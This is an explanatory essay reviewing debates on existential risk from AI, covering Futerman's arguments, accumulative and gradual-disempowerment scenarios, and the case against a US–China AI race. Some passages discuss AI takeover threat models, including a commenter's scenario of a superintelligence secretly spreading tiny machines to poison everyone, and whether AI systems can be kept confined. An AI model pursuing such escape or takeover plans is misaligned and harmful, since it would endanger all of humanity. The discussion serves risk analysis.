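Resilience and prevention work equally well against fallible AI, but resilience does nothing against a superintelligence that no defence can stop. The last row of the table is for a funder who does not know which kind to expect. In that case, halving vulnerability to fallible AI removes half a percentage point of risk, while halving the chance of the hazard removes three. Resilience would have to cost less than a sixth as much as prevention to be the better buy against AI alone. However, it would also help against pandemics and wars, which the table leaves out.

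Greg Colbourn, the third commenter, defended the second row. He thought a superintelligence would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees and could do thousands of years of thinking in a few hours. He suggested it might spread tiny machines everywhere undetected and use them to poison everyone at once. titotal answered that such a plan would have to work the first time with almost no testing. Some machines would probably activate early and alert researchers, others would fail in the cold, and the people who survived would fight back.

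They then argued about how far thinking can replace experiment. titotal argued that an immortal prehistoric man locked in a cave for 50,000 years would not come out knowing how to build a nuclear weapon. Even modern methods for predicting a single defect in a crystal take days on a supercomputer and give only a rough answer, which researchers have to check against experiments. Colbourn agreed that the man in the cave would fail, but said an AI would have the internet, sensors around the world and people it could pay or persuade to work in laboratories. titotal accepted that an AI with access to a suitable laboratory could probably build nanotechnology eventually, but did not accept that it could devise a flawless plan to kill everyone. By then, they disagreed largely about how much trial and error an AI could get through before anyone stopped it.

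titotal also expected smaller attacks to come first, because killing thousands of people is far easier than killing everyone. Survivors would learn how such systems behave, and governments would tighten the rules. Colbourn doubted it. Covid had killed more than 10 million people, he wrote, and governments still had not properly regulated research that makes viruses more dangerous. If titotal is right, the table undervalues resilience, because a world that survives a fallible AI may also be less likely to build an unstoppable one. If Colbourn is right, survival mostly buys time.

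How much warning people get depends on the speed of "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out two positions. On the gradual view, AI speeds up its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and weaker systems transform the world before AGI arrives. On the rapid view, AI takes over much of AI research and compresses years of progress into months or weeks. A gradual takeoff would strengthen titotal's case, but Manheim said that his claim held even if takeoff lasted decades, as long as people failed to notice the danger and stop it.

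Progress since 2022 has strengthened some of these arguments more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and that by March 2025 the best ones outscored experts with PhDs. AI systems now help with AI research, so the feedback loop Futerman described is less speculative than it was. Companies also routinely connect AI systems to the internet, as Colbourn predicted they would for economic reasons. Few developers are trying to keep their AI systems confined, though titotal may have been right that a careful developer could.

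titotal's point about experiments has held up better. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. And since nobody has built a superintelligence, the progress so far cannot show whether any defence would work against one. It makes the second row of the table more urgent, but doesn't show that 100% is the right number to put in it.

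### Catastrophe without an AI attack

All three commenters were mostly picturing an AI that attacks humanity. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe through many smaller harms. Kasirzadeh does not cite Futerman, but like him, she studies how failures spread through a connected global system.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the usual view, in which superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, the decisive hypothesis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Each disruption begins in one area, such as employment or elections, and spreads to others. Some disruptions reinforce themselves. For example, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. As society loses its ability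 to correct such problems, even a modest shock can make it collapse.

Her example is set in 2040 and called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

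The scenario is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first appears. Blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. Kasirzadeh also defines existential risk much as Ord does, so the collapse would have to be permanent to count. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity being lost by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid showed. That explains why a collapse might become global, but not why it would last. Under Futerman's broader definition, the collapse would count even if people later recovered.

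Atoosa Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and proposes developing it with computer simulations. In the meantime, she wants governments to prepare for both. For decisive risk, she recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the international controls on nuclear weapons. She wants regulators in many sectors to address accumulative risk by sharing what they see, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread between banks.

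Accumulated harms would also matter in the calculation above, because they make society more vulnerable to every hazard. A country where nobody trusts official information will handle a pandemic badly, whatever its cause. The complex approach could therefore make AI a higher priority, while shifting some attention from superintelligence to harms such as disinformation and job losses. Existential-risk researchers have often treated these harms as a separate subject.

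Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route, which they call gradual disempowerment. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises it, competition pushes people to rely on AI more and more, until society no longer responds to human wishes. For example, a company that insists on having humans make decisions might lose business to one that lets AI make them. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system were aligned with its users and did exactly what they wanted.

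*Against racing to AGI* also points out that one AI risk can fall as another rises. Evidence that misaligned AI is unlikely to take over might make catastrophic misuse more likely, presumably because an obedient AI is a better tool for someone who wants to do harm. Adding up the risks as if they were independent would miss this, as would assuming that they always make one another worse.

People who believe in a gradual route need not favor resilience. In a January 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, someone who co-wrote the work on gradual disempowerment called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That is true of efforts that do nothing to prevent extinction, but titotal and Manheim disagreed about whether resilience could help prevent it.

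MacAskill and Moorhouse widen the agenda in another way. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment because humanity will lose power for good if it fails and AI will solve our other problems if it succeeds. They expect AI to pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human institutions speed up much less. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would have to deal with new weapons, the rights of digital beings and AI-assisted attempts to seize power, and some of these problems would arrive before there was an aligned superintelligence to help. In Futerman's terms, faster change makes responses worse. But MacAskill and Moorhouse still think AI takeover deserves more attention than it gets, so they are arguing for doing more about AI in total.

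Other researchers have taken up or challenged these slower scenarios. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic AI risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and lists mass unemployment and concentrated power as accumulative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts in a new class of scenarios and criticises the mechanisms in that class. These mechanisms are open to criticism, since the MISTER scenario does not explain what would make the collapse permanent.

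Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader criticism, based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that almost none discussed the conditions AI development depends on, such as investment, politics and access to chips. Most treated AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing. This criticism resembles Futerman's complaint about studying hazards in isolation, but unlike him, they conclude that attention should shift from the worst possible outcomes to how companies and governments are using AI now.

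Their September 2024 search excluded books, blogs and other work that wasn't peer-reviewed, where much of this debate takes place. The omission they found in the literature also doesn't show that the danger is small, because a researcher who ignores the supply of chips may be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive and still be right about what it would do.

### The Cambridge fellowship's move to AI

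In 2024, ERA, a Cambridge research fellowship formerly called the Existential Risks Alliance, limited its eight-week summer programme to AI safety and governance. It had previously also supported research on biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war. It described the change as a way to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology".

A former manager at the fellowship asked what had changed, since the same description would have fitted AI in 2023. ERA gave three reasons, none of which depends on how large the risk from AI is. It said that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers and that ERA's former AI fellows had done especially well, accounting for four of the six success stories on its website. It also thought people early in their careers could make a difference more easily in AI than in established fields such as nuclear or climate policy.

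Futerman, who had been a fellow and later managed the climate research, called this "a bit of a strange justification". He argued that Cambridge's real advantage was that people working on different risks met there and studied how those risks overlap. London might better suit a programme devoted to AI. He also doubted the comparison of former fellows, since there had been only seven in climate change. Five of those had taken part the previous summer, and only three of the five had been available for work for more than three months. In one of the other non-AI groups, 75% of the 2022 fellows had gone on to jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI, about the same rate as the AI fellows.

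He gave a better argument for the move, which was that AI safety had more jobs for talented junior people. But many AI fellows might have found such work without the programme, or taken a job that someone almost as good would otherwise have filled. Fellows in other fields often had less background in existential risk, so the programme might have changed their careers more, though less predictably.

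Futerman's first objection reflects the complex approach, but most of the others are about careers and what would have happened anyway, which are ordinary EA considerations. A specialised fellowship is also compatible with pluralism as long as other programmes cover the remaining subjects, and ERA directed applicants with other interests to a programme at the University of Chicago. Pluralism would suffer if every programme specialised in AI. ERA has kept its focus on AI. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records a grant of £1,876,458 for two AI fellowship programmes and a conference, and ERA plans another AI fellowship for January 2027. Futerman thought the larger number of AI jobs decided the matter in favour of the move, though he was far from sure.

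## Futerman's later argument that responses to AI can add to the danger

In the 2022 talk, Futerman counted people's responses among the contributors to risk. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay he posted on the EA Forum in July 2024, he argued that one response to advanced AI, treating it as a race the United States must win, would make catastrophe more likely. The essay does not mention the talk, so reading it as a study of a harmful response is an interpretation. That reading fits the essay closely, because Futerman accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and asks what a frightened government would do about it.

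### The race that Aschenbrenner described

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". It forecast that AGI could arrive by 2027, which Kannegieter (2024) disputes in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to follow and to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. As Dubach summarises the plan in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the US government would absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028 and guard their work as closely as a new bomber. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years over China would leave time for safety work, such as an extra six months of alignment research at the critical moment.

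Futerman examines this plan using securitisation theory, from international relations. In this theory, someone with authority declares an issue a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, measures that would normally be unacceptable become acceptable. The number of deaths doesn't decide which issues are treated this way. In Futerman's example, pollution from a power plant near a border kills ten of the neighbouring country's citizens a year, and nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If a missile killed five of them, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

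It also matters whom the measures are meant to protect. National securitisation aims to protect the nation, usually through military strength and deterrence, while advocates of humanity macrosecuritisation aim to protect everyone and usually call for mutual restraint. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Word counts are a crude measure, but Aschenbrenner also wrote that "the United States must win".

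### How talk of a race could start one

Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner's story could be self-fulfilling. Once leaders believe their country needs the best AI to survive, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. During the Cold War, Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb project had failed. For the same reason, Futerman doubts that the United States would use a lead to slow down. Its government would have to treat AI as a matter of survival to win the lead, then stop treating it that way to use the lead for safety.

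The race could also start a war. If the United States seemed about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China might attack first. If China failed to notice the danger, the United States would have little reason to race.

Futerman also suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a government in emergency mode would pay for it, in which case Aschenbrenner was shortening the timeline he predicted. This argument now looks weak, because private investors in Stargate, a data-centre venture, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Futerman himself cited both figures in 2025. Companies are therefore racing without a national project, though governments could still make them faster and more secretive.

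Futerman thinks experts have a large influence on which story prevails. Scientists helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole and take nuclear winter seriously, but the physicists who wanted international control of atomic energy in the 1940s lost to advocates of national security. He thinks AI safety researchers are better placed than those physicists were. They have more money, some already hold influential posts, and AI companies have publicly admitted that their products might threaten humanity, which makes the threat harder to deny later. He calls Aschenbrenner's essay dangerous as well as wrong because the same community could spread either story.

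### Sears's historical cases

Futerman's evidence comes from a thesis by Nathan Sears, an international-relations scholar. Sears asked why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. He concluded that they fail when great powers fear one another more than the shared threat.

The clearest failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States kept its own. Futerman's list of at least partial successes includes the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the agreements on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

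He calls this evidence limited but still significant. The cases are few, and some do not closely resemble AI. The Montreal Protocol worked, but no country gained a military advantage from keeping the banned chemicals, so it is a poor guide to a technology that might decide wars. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after signing it.

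*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post that reproduces the thesis abstract, lists three conditions that Sears thought determine which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the people promoting each story have at home, and what leaders believe about the threat. If an unstable balance of power produces both the talk of national survival and the failed treaty, changing the talk may achieve little. Experts can try to change leaders' beliefs, but they can do much less about the balance of power between the United States and China. In a comment on Futerman's essay, Charlie Harrison likewise suspected that military and economic incentives might matter as much as rhetoric.

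Even the record on nuclear weapons is mixed. Futerman credits deterrence with helping to prevent war between great powers since 1945, although it grew out of the rivalry that defeated the Baruch Plan. Deterrence also came close to failing in the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy thought had between a one in three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war.

### Whether an agreement would last

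Stephen Clare, another commenter, complained that Futerman wrote as if governments were choosing between stories, and that he ignored their incentives. Clare quoted a passage in which Aschenbrenner argued that any treaty would be unstable because each side would be tempted to break out of it and reach superintelligence first. Futerman admitted he had missed the passage, but answered that states concerned mainly with their own survival might prefer a stable agreement, and that predicting that a treaty would fail could help make it fail.

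In a later reply, Futerman called instability the strongest argument against his model, but he thought people drew the wrong conclusion from it. Even if no treaty would last, governments could still regulate AI through ordinary politics, or treat it as a threat to humanity without a formal agreement. Aschenbrenner would have to rule out these options before calling a national race the best course. This is a fair answer to the claim that a race is inevitable, but it is weaker as advice, because a government that expects its rival to break a treaty is unlikely to trust it to follow voluntary safety standards.

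Futerman also conceded that his case would not convince someone who thinks cooperation is very hard, alignment is fairly easy, and an American lead would produce the best future. He said he set out to show that the story was dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner had barely defended those premises. But Clare pointed out that cooperation has dangers too, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. Futerman agreed that he needed to show a national race was worse, and said it was not obvious that global collaboration made such a regime more likely. Seth Herd, who leaned towards Aschenbrenner, thought neither side had settled the question.

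Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a different worry about Sears's earlier work. They warn that powerful states may present their own interests as humanity's, and that emergency measures taken in humanity's name could weaken normal politics. Futerman expects appeals to humanity to displace normal politics less than appeals to the nation do, but he left that argument for later. The issue matters for his proposals because a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need someone powerful enough to enforce it.

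### The Manhattan Trap

Futerman addressed instability more fully in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), written with Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group. They accept, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned with survival, but they argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival would have reason to attack before the project finished. Rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, so only a very rapid jump in ability would give a decisive advantage, and such a jump would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's courts and army.

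Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(These figures follow their written description. Under the usual convention, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.)

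If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would not race. Above 10, it would always do better to race, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks superintelligence is easy to control will assign a high value. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, so, like the earlier essay, they do not refute Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment. But they show more clearly than that essay how much the result depends on it.

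They also say that states can cooperate without adopting humanity's point of view. This is in tension with *Against Aschenbrenner*, because if a government can choose restraint by thinking carefully about its own survival, treating AI as a national-security issue need not lead to a race.

Inspections might be the weakest part of the plan. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that other countries could spot, though they admit that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make this harder. Commenters on a posted summary of *The Manhattan Trap* noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained strong models with limited chips, and that governments could race through private companies while denying it. One also doubted that there is a clear line between useful AI and superintelligence. That is the most serious objection, because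 the models companies sell also help them build better ones, so inspectors could not simply look for a separate project.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), which shortens the paper for AI Frontiers, proposes talks between the United States and China, followed by an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Futerman's profile on the same site describes him as an independent researcher on AI and SRM and a student at Oxford. An EA Forum profile saved in January 2025 said he was slowly moving from existential risk to insect welfare but was still working on slowing AI. He also published the review of SRM and tipping elements in 2025, so the move was at most partial.

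Other researchers have taken up the argument. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the paper and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which also draws on it, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues instead that faster development of AGI could make relations between rivals more stable.

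### Keeping a moratorium in place

Futerman would like a moratorium on superintelligence to last well beyond a few decades, if feasible. He describes it as a form of differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. A moratorium can last as long as the tools for maintaining it, including inspection methods and political institutions, improve faster than the means of building superintelligence. He accepts that this would drastically slow some areas of science, but thinks narrow AI systems could strengthen defences and allow much other research to continue.

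This explains what a moratorium would need but gives little reason to expect that governments could provide it. Each improvement in algorithms makes superintelligence cheaper to build in secret, so inspectors would have to keep getting better at detecting such projects. Futerman admits he finds it hard to say how long a moratorium could last.

He also thinks that a pause by one major power, especially the United States, could start a chain reaction if its government explained it well. Based on the payoffs above, this might work in a trust dilemma, where a visible pause gives the rival a reason to hold back too, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would keep going and could win the race. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argues that Britain should lead a pause. Britain would risk less by pausing than the United States would, so its pause would also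 do less to reassure China.

Futerman doesn't expect advocates to win a pause immediately. In an undated comment, he described their work as preparation for a time when politicians take more interest in AI. He has also called on people worried about existential risk and other critics of AI to treat their campaigns as a shared effort, perhaps around the message that it is dangerous to let companies build this technology.

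### Government action in 2026

*Please don't win the AI race* quotes Donald Trump's promise that America will win the AI race, but his administration has restricted American AI companies. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request.

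These actions fit only part of Futerman's prediction. A government used national-security powers on AI, and The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that by November it was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. This matches his fear of decisions behind closed doors. But the immediate effect was to delay access to AI, whereas he expected national securitisation to speed AI up. Limiting who can use a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one, so the race may continue out of public view.

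Like Katzke and Futerman, Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, appeals to each state's interests as well as to humanity's survival, arguing that no state benefits from a technology nobody can control. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. That delay is long by the industry's standards but much shorter than Futerman would like.

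On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Under the plan set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The language is close to humanity macrosecuritisation, but the measures resemble the ordinary regulation that Futerman listed among the alternatives to a race. The compact's success will depend heavily on the United States and China, which Britain cannot compel to join.
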